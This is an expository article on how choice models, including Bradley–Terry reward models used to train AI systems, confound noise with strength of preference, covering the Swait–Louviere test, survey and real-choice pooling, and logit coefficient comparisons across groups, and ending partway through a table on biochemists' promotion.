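# Telling choice noise apart from strength of preference across raters and datasets

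## Why a noisy rater and a nearly indifferent rater look alike

Choice models are statistical models that estimate how much people value options from the choices they make. Transport planners and health economists have long fitted them to surveys, and AI developers now fit them to people's judgements of which of two machine-written answers is better. With any of these models, an analyst who has only choices can estimate only the product of the difference in value between two options and the consistency with which the chooser acts on that difference. A rater who clearly prefers one answer but clicks carelessly may pick it only 60% of the time. A careful rater who barely prefers that answer may also pick it 60% of the time, so an analyst who sees only their choices can't tell the two raters apart.

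This ambiguity is often tolerable when an analyst studies one group alone, but it becomes a problem when the analyst compares groups. If one group's estimates are half as large as another's, the group may care half as much, or its choices may be twice as noisy. Vass, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Scale heterogeneity in healthcare discrete choice experiments*, warn health researchers that an apparent difference in preferences between subgroups may come from differences in taste, choice consistency or both.

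### Choice experiments and reward models

A discrete choice experiment is a survey that repeatedly asks people to pick one of several options, each described by a few attributes that vary from question to question. It suits goods that have no market price and policies that do not exist yet. *Discrete choice models* (Davis, Burton and Kragt, 2016) describes an experiment in which 318 people chose among packages meant to offset ecological damage from a project. The packages differed in location, in which of two bird species they protected, and in how much of the offset was "direct". Analysts use such choices to estimate a taste weight for each attribute, which is the utility that one unit of the attribute adds or takes away.

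A reward model scores each response of an AI system. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Annotators see a prompt with two candidate responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers train the reward model so that the difference between two scores predicts which response the annotators marked, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. In that last step, a larger score difference shifts more probability from the lower-scoring response to the higher-scoring one.

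### Utility plus noise

Both kinds of work are based on random utility theory. Each option has a modelled utility, u, and a noise term, ε, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions*, by Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire, explains the theory for travellers choosing routes and modes of transport, but the theory doesn't depend on what is being chosen.

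With two options i and j, the chooser picks i when uᵢ + εᵢ is greater than uⱼ + εⱼ. Write Δu for the utility gap, uᵢ − uⱼ. The chooser then picks i whenever Δu is greater than εⱼ − εᵢ, so the chance of choosing i depends on how that difference in noise varies. If it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the result is the probit model:

P(i over j) = Φ(Δu/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The form goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who stated it as a general law in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* and pointed out that its simplest case underlies Edward Thorndike's earlier procedure for scaling the quality of handwriting and children's drawings.

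If instead the two noise terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a slightly lopsided bell curve), their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the result is the logit model:

P(i over j) = 1/(1 + exp(−λΔu))

The number λ is the scale parameter. Each noise term has variance π²/(6λ²), so its standard deviation is inversely proportional to λ, about 1.28 at λ = 1 and half that at λ = 2. Reward learning uses the same equation but calls the logit model for pairs the Bradley–Terry model, λ the rationality parameter (usually written β), and 1/λ the temperature.

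In *Note on the scale parameter*, Bierlaire shows that every option becomes equally likely as λ falls towards zero, and that the chooser always takes the option with the highest modelled utility as λ grows without limit. Between these extremes, a smaller difference in utility is enough to shift the odds when λ is higher, which is why *Scale and rate heterogeneity in the EQ-5D-5L valuation*, a study of how people value states of health, equates a larger scale parameter with more sensitivity.

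### What counts as noise

The noise term ε includes carelessness, but also everything else that affects choices and is left out of the modelled utility. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire assume a chooser who discriminates perfectly between the options, and attribute all the uncertainty to the analyst. They give four sources of uncertainty, which the economist Charles Manski listed in 1977: unobserved attributes, unobserved differences in taste between people, measurement errors, and proxy variables used in place of the real ones. Suppose a commuter always takes the slower train because a friend rides it. That commuter is perfectly consistent, but in a model of many commuters that includes only travel time and fare, such choices count as noise and lower the estimate of λ.

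Thurstone attributed the noise to perception. An observer who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days will not always give the same answer, because the quality they see in each sample fluctuates. Some samples are more ambiguous than others, so the amount of fluctuation can depend on the sample as much as on the observer. Equal vote shares therefore imply equal gaps in quality only if the noise is also equal. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) gives an example with three samples, A, B and C, each more ambiguous than the one before. The true gap in quality between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B, but 71% of judgements favour B over A and 71% favour C over B, because the extra ambiguity exactly cancels the effect of the larger gap.

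Xing (2026) makes the same point about reward learning in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separating comparisons that are hard because the two answers are close in value from those that are hard because a large difference is hidden. Annotators may split evenly between a sound answer and a fluent one with a subtle but serious error. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those votes gives the two answers nearly equal scores, although a rater with time to check would strongly prefer the sound one.

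When an analyst pools votes from several people, disagreement between them also ends up in the noise. If six annotators out of ten prefer one response, the logit formula with λ = 1 gives a gap of about 0.4 between the two scores. Ten people who hardly care could produce that split, and so could six who firmly prefer one response and four who firmly prefer the other. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley–Terry model fixes the noise in advance, so it can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between the scores. Giving each response its own noise variance does not solve this by itself, because pairwise choices alone do not determine both the scores and the variances.

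In behavioural terms, λ therefore describes consistency, meaning how reliably a chooser picks the option with the higher modelled utility. A low value does not show that the rater is at fault, because the questions may have been hard or the model may have left out something the rater considered.

### The product of gap and scale

The logit formula uses the utility gap Δu only in the product λΔu. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant c and dividing λ by c leaves this product unchanged, because (λ/c) × (cΔu) = λΔu. In the probit formula, the same change multiplies both Δu and σ by c, and c cancels, so the choice probabilities stay the same in both models.

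For example, one rater might have λ = 2, while another has λ = 1 but feels every difference twice as strongly.

| Comparison | First rater's gap (λ = 2) | Second rater's gap (λ = 1) | λΔu for both | Chance of picking the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Y | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The two raters match on every comparison, so asking them about more pairs of this kind, or about the same pairs again, does not help tell them apart. With enough answers, an analyst can estimate as precisely as they like that λΔu is 2 for comparison Z, and still not know whether the multiplier λ is 2 and the gap Δu is 1, or the reverse. Xing shows formally that when both are unknown, a label gives information only about their product.

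A change in noise can therefore look like a change in preference. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the preferences come from a simulated labeller, so the researchers can set the temperature themselves. Doubling it has the same effect as halving every gap, so the labeller's accuracy on a pair it got right 90% of the time drops to 75%. (Halving the gap takes the square root of the odds, which fall from 9:1 to 3:1. The probit model gives about 74%.) In a small test environment, the paper's method for correcting faulty reward functions could handle a temperature of 1.1 but did worse at 2.

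Preference data cannot directly show how much real people differ in λ, because nobody knows the true gaps. Xing used a perceptual task in which the experimenters had set the gaps. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The slope linking the known gap to the log-odds of a correct choice ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another, a factor of six. With a gap of one step and no bias towards either bar, these two participants would choose correctly 61% and 94% of the time. An analyst who didn't know the angles could have concluded that one participant faced differences six times as large as the other's. The factor of six need not hold for annotators of text, because the task is different and the slope reflects attention and effort as well as eyesight. Still, the result is a good reason to check whether annotators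 are equally consistent rather than assume it.

### What a reported coefficient means

Since λ and the utilities cannot both be free, the analyst has to fix the units. Thurstone used the standard deviation of the noise as the unit, and modern software does much the same. For logit models the convention is λ = 1, which sets the variance of each noise term at π²/6, or about 1.64. As SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure* explains, the coefficients then express the effect of each attribute relative to the standard deviation of the unobserved factors. This convention alone makes the coefficients about 1.28 times as large as they would be in a model with a noise variance of 1.

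Every coefficient in a table of logit results is the product λb, where λ is the scale and b is the taste weight, even if the column heading reads "preference". Setting λ to 1 does not make any rater's noise equal to 1. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose point out that saying scale "is normalised" amounts to admitting that only the product has been estimated.

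*The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on fitting AI models to individual users, uses another convention. It requires each user's reward weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, and uses the temperature to account for the overall size of the coefficients. A user with estimated coefficients of 3 and 1 gets weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and a temperature of 0.25. A user with coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5 gets the same weights and a temperature of 0.5. The answer is unique only because of the constraint. A user who cared twice as much about everything would appear to be a more decisive user with ordinary preferences.

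A coefficient has the same sign under any convention because λ is positive. Within one source, where a single λ multiplies every coefficient, their order and ratios also stay the same. Suppose a survey of bus passengers gives −0.06 for each minute of travel and −0.30 for each dollar of fare. Dividing the first by the second cancels λ and gives a willingness to pay of 20 cents to save a minute. The order and ratios are only guaranteed if λ is constant within the source, though, and Xing constructs a case in which noise that varies from pair to pair puts the fitted ranking in the wrong order.

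Coefficient sizes can't be compared directly between sources. Suppose a second survey gives −0.03 per minute and −0.15 per dollar, half the size of the first survey's coefficients. Its passengers would also pay 20 cents to save a minute. They may mind travel time half as much, but a longer questionnaire or a vaguer description of the buses could also have halved the coefficients. Comparing significance tests is no safer. By Xing's lower bound, the number of labels needed to establish which of two options is better grows roughly with the inverse square of λΔu when that product is small, so halving λ quadruples the number. An attribute can therefore look important in one dataset and unimportant in another of the same size, even when people in both weigh it equally.

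The unknown λ also matters for prediction. Bierlaire notes that a scale parameter still exists when the data cannot identify it, and that analysts need to remember this when they apply a model. If people answer a survey more erratically than they buy tickets, a forecast of ticket sales that uses the survey's coefficients unchanged will put the market shares too close together.

The one recognisable sign of a difference in noise is that it changes all the coefficients by the same factor. If the second bus survey had given −0.03 per minute and −0.30 per dollar, no single multiplier could have turned the first survey's coefficients into the second's. Sampling error aside, the two groups would have to differ in how they trade time against money.

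## Testing whether two datasets differ in preferences or only in noise

A difference in noise alone multiplies every coefficient by the same factor. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a statistical test based on this fact in the *Journal of Marketing Research*. The analyst first checks whether a single multiplier could account for all the differences between two sets of coefficients. If it could, and only then, the analyst tests whether that multiplier differs from 1.

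The multiplier is the relative scale, the ratio of one dataset's λ to the other's. A relative scale of 0.5 can mean twice as much noise or half as much concern about every attribute, so the Swait–Louviere test can detect only differences in how people trade one attribute against another. "Equal tastes" therefore means that the ratios between taste weights are the same in both datasets.

### Plotting one set of coefficients against the other

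Suppose survey A gives coefficients of 1.0, −0.6 and 0.4 for three attributes, and survey B gives 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. With A's coefficients on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, the three points lie on a line through the origin with a slope of 0.5. The slope is B's scale relative to A's. If noise explains the difference between the surveys, B's noise has twice the standard deviation of A's and four times the variance.

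Suppose B had given coefficients of 0.5, −0.6 and 0.2. Their ratios to A's are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so no line through the origin fits all three points and the two groups must differ in taste. The plot doesn't show which taste differs, though. If λ in B is half of λ in A, people in B put twice as much weight on the second attribute as people in A do. If λ is the same in both, they put the same weight on the second attribute and half as much on the other two.

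Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, extend the plot to several datasets. They put one dataset's estimates on the horizontal axis. If tastes are equal, the estimates from each of the other datasets fall on their own straight line through the origin. They leave out the constants that many models include for each named option, such as "train" or "bus". A constant captures the average effect of everything the model omits about an option, and that effect can differ between datasets even when people weigh the listed attributes in the same way.

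They treat the plot as a diagnostic, not a test, because estimated coefficients contain sampling error and would scatter around the line even if the true values lay exactly on it. The units also affect how the plot looks. A price coefficient is a hundred times smaller when price is measured in cents instead of dollars, so a real disagreement about price can be hard to see among the points near the origin.

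### The test step by step

The formal test compares log-likelihoods. A model's log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the choices people actually made, so a value closer to zero means a better fit. There are four steps:

1. Fit the model to each dataset alone and add the two log-likelihoods.
2. Fit one model to both datasets together, with common taste weights and a relative scale, μ, for the second dataset. The first dataset's scale stays at 1.
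3. Take twice the difference between the log-likelihoods from steps 1 and 2. If this statistic is too large to be chance, reject equal tastes and stop.
4. Otherwise, fit the pooled data again with μ fixed at 1. Twice the loss in log-likelihood compared with step 2 is the statistic for equal scale.

Ordinary logit software has no setting for μ, so the second step needs a workaround. *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid search, which works because multiplying a utility by μ has the same effect as multiplying every attribute by μ. The analyst picks a trial value, multiplies all the explanatory variables in the second dataset by it, stacks the two datasets and fits an ordinary model. The analyst repeats this for a range of values and keeps the one with the highest log-likelihood. Software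 that can estimate μ along with the other parameters gives the same answer and also a standard error for μ. The standard errors from a grid search are a little too small because they don't include the uncertainty in μ.

Here is an invented example with five taste weights.

| Model | Log-likelihood | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A alone | −820.0 | 5 |
| Dataset B alone | −910.0 | 5 |
| Pooled, relative scale estimated | −1,733.5 | 6 |
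| Pooled, relative scale fixed at 1 | −1,741.0 | 5 |

The separate models' log-likelihoods sum to −1,730.0, so the statistic for equal tastes is 2 × 3.5 = 7.0. This is below the 5% threshold of 9.49 for four degrees of freedom, so the analyst does not reject equal tastes. The statistic for equal scale is 2 × 7.5 = 15.0, far above the threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom. On this evidence, a single scale multiplier different from 1 is enough to explain the differences between the datasets.

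The order matters because μ is supposed to be a factor that all the coefficients share. If they don't share one, software will still return a best-fitting μ, but it will be a compromise between conflicting ratios. Its value will depend on which attributes varied most in the questions.

### Counting the degrees of freedom

The degrees of freedom equal the number of parameters the analyst saves by assuming equal tastes. With K common taste weights, the separate models use 2K parameters and the pooled model uses K + 1, so the test has K − 1 degrees of freedom. Hensher and colleagues, who include both inventors of the test, give the same number. Constants estimated separately for each dataset appear in both counts and cancel. With only one common coefficient, there is nothing to test, because any single point lies on some line through the origin.

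In a mixed logit model, taste weights vary between people, and the analyst estimates the average and spread of each weight. Each attribute then has two parameters, so Jin and colleagues use 2κ − 1 degrees of freedom for κ attributes, and one for the scale test.

Some applied papers instead use K + 1, which is the number of parameters in the pooled model, not the number of restrictions. In the invented example, this would raise the threshold for rejecting equal tastes from 9.49 to 12.59. The test would then wrongly reject equal tastes only about 1.3% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and it would miss more real differences.

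The degrees of freedom can also be set too low. Natsky, Vakulin and colleagues (2022), in *Preferred Attributes of Care Pathways for Obstructive Sleep Apnoea*, compared two groups of Australians, 421 with a diagnosis and 1,033 at high risk but undiagnosed. They concluded that the groups had different preferences because their test statistic, 153.7, exceeded the threshold of 40.1 for 27 degrees of freedom. The 27 appears to be the 26 average taste weights plus one, but the model also estimated a spread for each weight, which makes 52 parameters per group.

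The fit statistics that Natsky and colleagues report imply that the pooled model also had 52 parameters, and therefore none for relative scale. Their comparison thus tested equal tastes and equal scale together, with 52 degrees of freedom and a threshold of about 70. The test statistic of 153.7 is still far above that threshold, so the two groups clearly differ in some way. But a difference in noise could account for part or all of the result.

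### A simulated comparison and the Poe test

*Taste or Scale?* (2026, *Medical Decision Making*) demonstrates the full procedure on simulated data, in which 500 patients and 500 caregivers each make three choices between two cancer treatments and no treatment. The treatments differ in months of life gained, survival rate, severity of side effects and cost. According to the paper, the two groups had the same taste weights but different amounts of noise.

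The statistic for equal tastes was 7.87, which was not significant even at the 10% level, and the statistic for equal scale was 134.1. Both results were correct, since the simulated data differed in scale but not in tastes. A single simulated dataset can show how to carry out the test, but measuring how often it gives the wrong result takes many.

*Taste or Scale?* adds a second check based on willingness to pay. This is a ratio of two estimated coefficients, so λ cancels and the analyst can compare it directly between groups. However, the ratio can have a very lopsided distribution, especially when the cost coefficient is close to zero, and the usual formulas for comparing two averages then give misleading results.

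In 2005, Gregory Poe, Kelly Giraud and John Loomis published a way around this problem, known as the Poe test. The analyst draws many sets of coefficients for each group to reflect the uncertainty in the estimates, then calculates willingness to pay for each draw. The test subtracts every value in the second group from every value in the first. The share of differences below zero works like a one-sided p-value. If only 1% are below zero, the first group is almost certainly willing to pay more, and if about half are, there is no evidence that either group is willing to pay more.

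None of the three comparisons in the simulation was significant at the 5% level, with two-sided p-values of 0.054 for months gained, 0.31 for survival and 0.87 for side effects. The paper calls the gaps negligible, but the estimated differences were about $8,000 per month of life and $28,000 per ten percentage points of survival, which are very large for treatments that cost between $5,000 and $20,000. They were not significant because the estimates were so imprecise. With real data, the same result would not have ruled out a substantial difference in taste.

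The likelihood ratio test and the Poe test can also disagree. Ohdoko (2008), in *Comparison of Complete Combinatorial and Likelihood Ratio Test*, used surveys about choosing a flat near Kobe and near Yokohama to test whether a value for cleaner air from one city could be used in the other. The Swait–Louviere likelihood ratio test rejected equality, with a statistic of 116.94. The Poe test on willingness to pay for cleaner air gave 0.338 and did not reject equality.

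Ohdoko explains the conflict by supposing that the coefficients in one city are a constant multiple of those in the other. If the pooled model included a relative scale, as described in the poster, this can't be the reason, because the scale would account for that multiple. The tests probably conflict because the likelihood ratio test also covered other attributes, such as floor space and distance from the station, while the Poe test covered only one ratio. Someone who wants to transfer a single price needs only that ratio to match, but a p-value of 0.338 is weak support for treating the prices in the two cities as equal.

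### Reading a failure to reject

Hensher and colleagues make a strong case for treating noise as the default explanation. They count more than a dozen tests of whether coefficients are proportional, across different kinds of data, places and times, with few serious rejections. They also argue that many published differences between product categories, contexts or market segments were probably differences in error variance. In their view, researchers who report a difference in preferences should now have to show that noise cannot explain it.

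How much those results count for depends on whether the tests could have detected a difference. In the study by Jin and colleagues, people in Beijing chose between car, taxi, public transport and a car-sharing service. The researchers tested whether it mattered if each mode's name appeared as a column heading or as one attribute among the others. They combined two ways of designing the questions with two ways of showing them, and did not find that the coefficients differed between the four versions. But only 198 people passed the screening question, and each answered three questions per version. With 594 choices per version to estimate eight average weights and the spread of six of them, the test could easily have missed moderate differences in taste.

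An undetected difference in taste also distorts the second test. Suppose the true coefficients are 1.0, −0.6 and 0.4 in one group and 1.0, −0.3 and 0.4 in the other. Both groups have the same λ, but the second cares half as much about the second attribute. If the sample is too small to reject equal tastes, the analyst will fit a pooled model in which only the scale can differ between groups. The estimated relative scale will be somewhat below 1, and the analyst may wrongly report that the second group is noisier.

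Exact proportionality between the two sets of coefficients is a strict requirement, and each added attribute makes it stricter. With a large enough sample, the test will reject it over differences too small to matter, so it helps to report the size of the differences along with the test result. An analyst can give the ratio of each pair of coefficients with a confidence interval, or show how much predicted choices change when the two groups share one set of taste weights.

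### When tastes do differ

Browne, Manenzhe and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention*, surveyed 400 young women in Tshwane, South Africa, and 400 in Harare, Zimbabwe. Each woman answered nine questions, choosing between two hypothetical implants in each. The implants differed in length, flexibility, how long they protected against HIV, whether a clinic had to remove them, and how many rods and insertion sites they needed.

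The Swait–Louviere test rejected equal tastes, with a statistic of 44.47. The researchers then modelled Zimbabwe and South Africa separately, without testing for a difference in scale. More noise in South Africa could not explain the difference between the two sets of estimates, because it would have shrunk every coefficient by the same proportion. In Zimbabwe, the weights for the number of rods and insertion sites ranged from 0.37 for a single rod to −0.58 for two rods in separate sites, while in South Africa none of these weights differed significantly from zero. Yet women in both countries cared strongly about how long the implant lasted.

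Results from separate models can still be compared as ratios within each dataset, because λ cancels. Browne and colleagues express the importance of each attribute relative to duration, the most important attribute in both countries. The number of rods and insertion sites was about half as important as duration in Zimbabwe and was the least important attribute in South Africa. The data can't show whether Zimbabwean women were more or less consistent than South African women, or whether they cared more about duration in absolute terms.

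A rejection can occur even when both groups hold the same values. Hensher and colleagues point out that the groups may have considered different options or used different rules to choose between them, and that the context, framing or order of the questions can cause such differences. An analyst who finds that two surveys differ should therefore check whether the questions were the same and were asked in the same way before concluding that people's values differ.

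### Fixing one attribute as equal

Researchers who want to estimate relative scale when tastes differ have to assume that at least one taste weight is the same in both groups. Tully, Bernsten and colleagues (2020) did this in *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research*, which surveyed 1,004 people in Scotland and 974 in Sweden. Six times, each respondent chose between two research projects that would link anonymised health records with other data, or rejected both.

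Most of the Scottish coefficients were larger than the Swedish ones. Tully and colleagues fitted a pooled model with a scale term, letting every coefficient differ between the countries except those for research purpose. The scale term was estimated at 0.242 (p = 0.052). It is a logarithm, so the estimate means that the Scottish λ was about 1.27 times the Swedish one. They took this as a sign that the Scottish respondents chose more consistently.

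The figure follows almost entirely from the choice of attribute. Dividing the Scottish coefficients by the Swedish ones, from the separate models, gives these ratios:

| Attribute | Scottish coefficient ÷ Swedish coefficient |
|---|---|
| Who does the research | 1.27 to 1.60 |
| Which data they link | 1.30 to 2.38 |
| Purpose of the research | 1.27 for both levels |
| Who keeps the profit | 1.46 to 1.91 |
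| Who oversees the research | 0.23 to 0.82 |

The estimated relative scale of 1.27 is the ratio for purpose. If the team had assumed equal tastes about profit, the estimate would have been about 1.5 or more. Assuming equal tastes about oversight would have put it below 1, making the Scottish respondents appear less consistent than the Swedish ones. The choices give almost no basis for preferring one of these assumptions, because the other coefficients can adjust to whichever one the analyst makes.

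The team chose the purpose attribute because its coefficients did not differ significantly between the countries in a pooled model without a scale term. In the published table, however, one of the two differences is significant at the 5% level. The choice is also circular, because similar raw coefficients indicate similar tastes only if the scales are already similar, and the scales are what the analyst is trying to estimate. Picking the attribute with the most similar raw coefficients also pushes the estimated relative scale towards 1.

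An assumption like this needs support from outside the choice data. For example, researchers might give both groups a question with a known right answer, or use an attribute they have good reason to think both groups value equally. The sociologist Paul Allison's test for comparing logit coefficients between groups also depends on some coefficients being equal. Even without such an assumption, the Scottish and Swedish data support the conclusion that oversight mattered more in Sweden relative to the other attributes, because its ratios don't fit the pattern of all the rest.

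### Combining survey answers with real choices

Relative scale is also used in models that combine what people say they would choose in surveys (stated preferences) with what they actually chose (revealed preferences). Real choices reflect real money and time, but they provide no data on services that don't exist yet, and travel time and cost often rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A survey can vary time and cost independently, but its answers may be biased, and may be more or less noisy than real choices.

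Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed estimating both together in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990). Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, write the modelled utilities as follows:

Real choices: V = b·x + a·w

Survey answers: V = μ(b·x + c·z)

Here x contains the attributes that both sources share, and b contains their common taste weights. The terms a·w and c·z cover what is specific to one source, such as constants, survey biases or a new service that only the survey describes. The relative scale μ allows the amount of noise to differ between the survey and the real choices. The analyst adds the two log-likelihoods and chooses all the parameters to maximise the sum. Forecasts then use the utilities on the scale of the real choices, adding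 c·z only for features that the new service will have.

The case study is about a Japanese rail corridor where the operator was considering more trains with high-grade carriages. The joint model's estimate of μ was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, and Morikawa and colleagues concluded that the survey and the real choices were about equally noisy. But they interpreted μ without first testing whether tastes were the same in both. Their log-likelihoods are −149.25 for the real choices, −271.18 for the survey and −427.59 for the joint model. The resulting test statistic for the four common weights is 14.3, above the threshold of 7.81 with three degrees of freedom, so the test would have rejected equal tastes.

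The separate estimates of the value of an hour's travel time on a business trip also differ, at about 1,500 yen from the real choices and 400 yen from the survey. The joint model's estimate is 560 yen. The statistic probably overstates the conflict, because it treats survey answers as independent even though many people answered several questions. The survey part also used only bus and car passengers, so the two sources describe partly different people. Still, a μ close to 1 doesn't show that the noise is equal when tastes may differ between the two sources.

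The joint model predicted a rail share of 73.5%, and the observed share was 73.6%. This match is weak evidence that the tastes were equal, because a logit model with a separate constant for each mode will match the observed shares whatever its other coefficients are.

### The nested logit device

Joint estimation once required special programming, and Morikawa and his co-authors wrote their own program. They also describe a three-step method that works in ordinary software. First, the analyst fits a model to the survey data alone. Second, the analyst uses the estimated utilities as a single variable in a model of the real choices and takes the inverse of that variable's coefficient as μ. Third, the analyst multiplies the survey's attributes by μ so that the two datasets can be pooled.

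The common shortcut is to use a nested logit program. Nested logit is a model for options that fall into groups, such as "bus" and "train" within "public transport". It gives each group a utility equal to a parameter θ times the logarithm of the sum of exp(V) over its members. To combine two datasets, the analyst puts every survey option in a group of its own. The sum then has only one term, exp(V), so the group's utility is θV. If all the survey groups share one θ and the real options keep θ = 1, the shared θ is the survey's scale relative to the real choices. These groups are only a computing device, so θ can be larger than 1, which the usual interpretation of nested logit doesn't allow.

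Some programs, though, define this parameter as the inverse of the relative scale. In *A Comparison of Elasticities Derived from Multinomial Logit, Nested Logit*, Hensher and Louviere combined a survey of commuters in Australian cities with those commuters' real trips. They fixed the parameter at 1 for real choices and estimated values between 0.40 and 0.56 for the survey options. These low values mean that the survey was less noisy than the real choices, though a reader could easily assume the opposite. The cost coefficient was −0.548 in the survey-only model and −0.283 in the joint model. The joint coefficients have to be about doubled to match the survey's own, so the survey's λ was about twice that of the real choices.

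Hensher and colleagues have the same difficulty in a related example. They first describe ride-sharing and bus travel as having larger unexplained components than the other modes, but later interpret the same parameters as showing that these two have less random variance. An analyst can avoid such mistakes by multiplying the joint coefficients by the supposed relative scale and checking that the result resembles the coefficients from the separate fit.

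Scale and variance are also easy to mix up. Hensher and colleagues report Morikawa's comparison of real and stated choices between rail and car in the Netherlands, in which the survey's relative scale was 0.27. They infer that the error variance was about four times as large in the survey as in the real choices. But the scale, λ, is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the error, so the standard deviation was nearly four times as large and the variance about 14 times.

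Taken at face value, the survey's λ was about a quarter of the real choices' λ in the Netherlands, but about a third larger than the real choices' λ in Japan and twice as large in Australia. There is no general rule that people choose more erratically in surveys than in real life. Feit, Beltramo and Feinberg (2010) write in *Reality Check* that combining survey data with real choices requires a scale parameter, but that several modelling issues remain unresolved.

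### When the model itself is wrong

The test assumes that the utility formula is right for both datasets. Suppose people's dislike of a price grows with its square root, so that an extra dollar matters less when the price is already high. One survey offers prices between $1 and $4, and another offers prices between $9 and $16. A straight line through the first range falls by 0.33 per dollar, and one through the second falls by 0.14. Everyone has the same tastes and the same λ, but with enough data the analyst will reject equal tastes, because the price coefficients differ by a factor of more than two while the others match.

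Analysts can also make the opposite mistake, reporting a difference in consistency when the groups actually differ in how varied their tastes are. If people in one group disagree with each other more than people in the other do, a model with a single set of taste weights treats that disagreement as noise, and its coefficients shrink, often by roughly similar proportions. A mixed logit model reduces this risk by estimating the spread of tastes directly, but it needs more parameters and makes the test less powerful.

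A single relative scale also implies that all the options within a dataset are equally noisy. *Combining Sources of Preference Data*, a working paper from the University of Sydney, treats unequal noise within a source as central to the problem of combining data. In the survey data, a nested logit model estimated that a 1% rise in fuel cost reduced the probability of driving alone by 0.80%. When Hensher and Louviere gave each option its own variance, the estimated reduction was only 0.47%.

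This problem can also affect ratios, such as willingness to pay. Hensher and colleagues fitted eleven models to one survey about a proposed high-speed railway in Australia, changing only the assumptions about the noise. The estimated value of an hour of travel time ranged from $4.63 in the simplest logit model to $8.37 in a model that let the variance differ between options. If the noise varies between options in only one dataset, two groups with the same tastes can seem to value time differently, and comparing their willingness to pay won't reveal the error.

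### How often health researchers check

Wright, Vass and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for scale heterogeneity in healthcare-related discrete choice experiments*, reviewed every health choice experiment published between 1990 and February 2016. They found 626, of which 278 compared the preferences of different groups. Of those 278, only 49 discussed whether the groups might differ in scale, and 18 used a formal method to address it. Five studies plotted the coefficients and four used the Swait–Louviere test.

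Of the studies that tested for a difference in scale, 13 (65%) found one. The rate across all group comparisons could differ, because researchers may be more likely to test when they already suspect a difference, and a positive result can come from a misspecified model or an arbitrary restriction. Still, 65% is high enough to make an untested assumption of equal noise hard to defend. The 229 studies that never raised the issue are at risk of error if they compared the coefficients themselves, but comparisons of willingness to pay or relative importance do not require equal scales.

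## Comparing logit and probit coefficients between groups

Sociologists met the same problem in regressions with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person wins promotion. They often fit one logit or probit model to men and another to women, then compare the coefficients. *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) showed that the coefficients can differ even when the underlying effects are equal, because one group's outcomes may depend more on factors the model leaves out.

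### What a coefficient measures

The usual derivation assumes that a continuous variable, y*, lies behind the outcome. In a study of promotion, y* would be a person's propensity for promotion. With one explanatory variable, x:

y* = α₀ + α₁x + σε

The outcome is "yes" when y* is above a threshold. The latent effect, α₁, is the change in y* when x rises by one unit. The term σε stands for every other influence. The variance of ε is fixed, so σ determines the residual standard deviation. As in the earlier models, the software sets σ to 1, so the coefficient in the output is:

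β₁ = α₁/σ

This is the product λb again, with the latent effect α₁ as the taste weight b and 1/σ as the scale parameter λ. If an analyst could observe y*, an ordinary linear regression would estimate α₁ itself, whatever the residual variance.

Suppose the latent effect of x is 1 in each of two groups, and a probit model is fitted to each group separately. In the first group the residual variance is 1, so the coefficient is 1. In the second group, omitted causes add 3 to the residual variance, which raises it to 4. The residual standard deviation is then 2, so the coefficient is 0.5. The omitted causes shrink the coefficient even if they are unrelated to x. In a linear regression, omitting a cause unrelated to x makes the estimate of x's effect less precise but does not bias it.

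Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, illustrates this with artificial data in which IQ and sex both affect whether students go to university, but IQ is unrelated to sex. The coefficient for IQ is 0.80 in a logit model without sex and 0.99 in a model with it. In a set of simulations, the true coefficient of one variable is 1 and the analyst omits a second, unrelated variable. The estimate falls to 0.95 when the omitted variable's own coefficient is 0.5, to 0.84 when it is 1, and to 0.61 when it is 2. Mood says effects of this size are common in practice.

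*Fitting heterogeneous choice models with oglm* (Williams, 2010) shows that unequal residual variation can also hide or reverse a real difference between groups. If the latent effects and the residual standard deviation are both twice as large in the second group, the two groups have identical coefficients. If the effects are twice as large but the standard deviation is three times as large, the second group's coefficients are a third smaller than the first group's.

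### The promotion of biochemists

Allison's example uses the careers of 301 male and 177 female biochemists who were assistant professors in the United States. Each year in the post counts as one observation, which gives 1,741 for men and 1,056 for women. The outcome is whether the person became an associate professor that year. These are the logit coefficients:

| Variable | Men | Women | Women ÷ men |
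|---|---|---|---|
| Years as assistant professor | 1.909 | 1.408 | 0.74 |
| Years squared | −0.143 | −0.096 | 0.67 |
| Selectivity of undergraduate college | 0.216 | 0.055 | 0.26 |
| Number of articles | 0.074 | 0.034 | 0.46 |
| Prestige of department | −0.431 | −0.371 | 0.86 |

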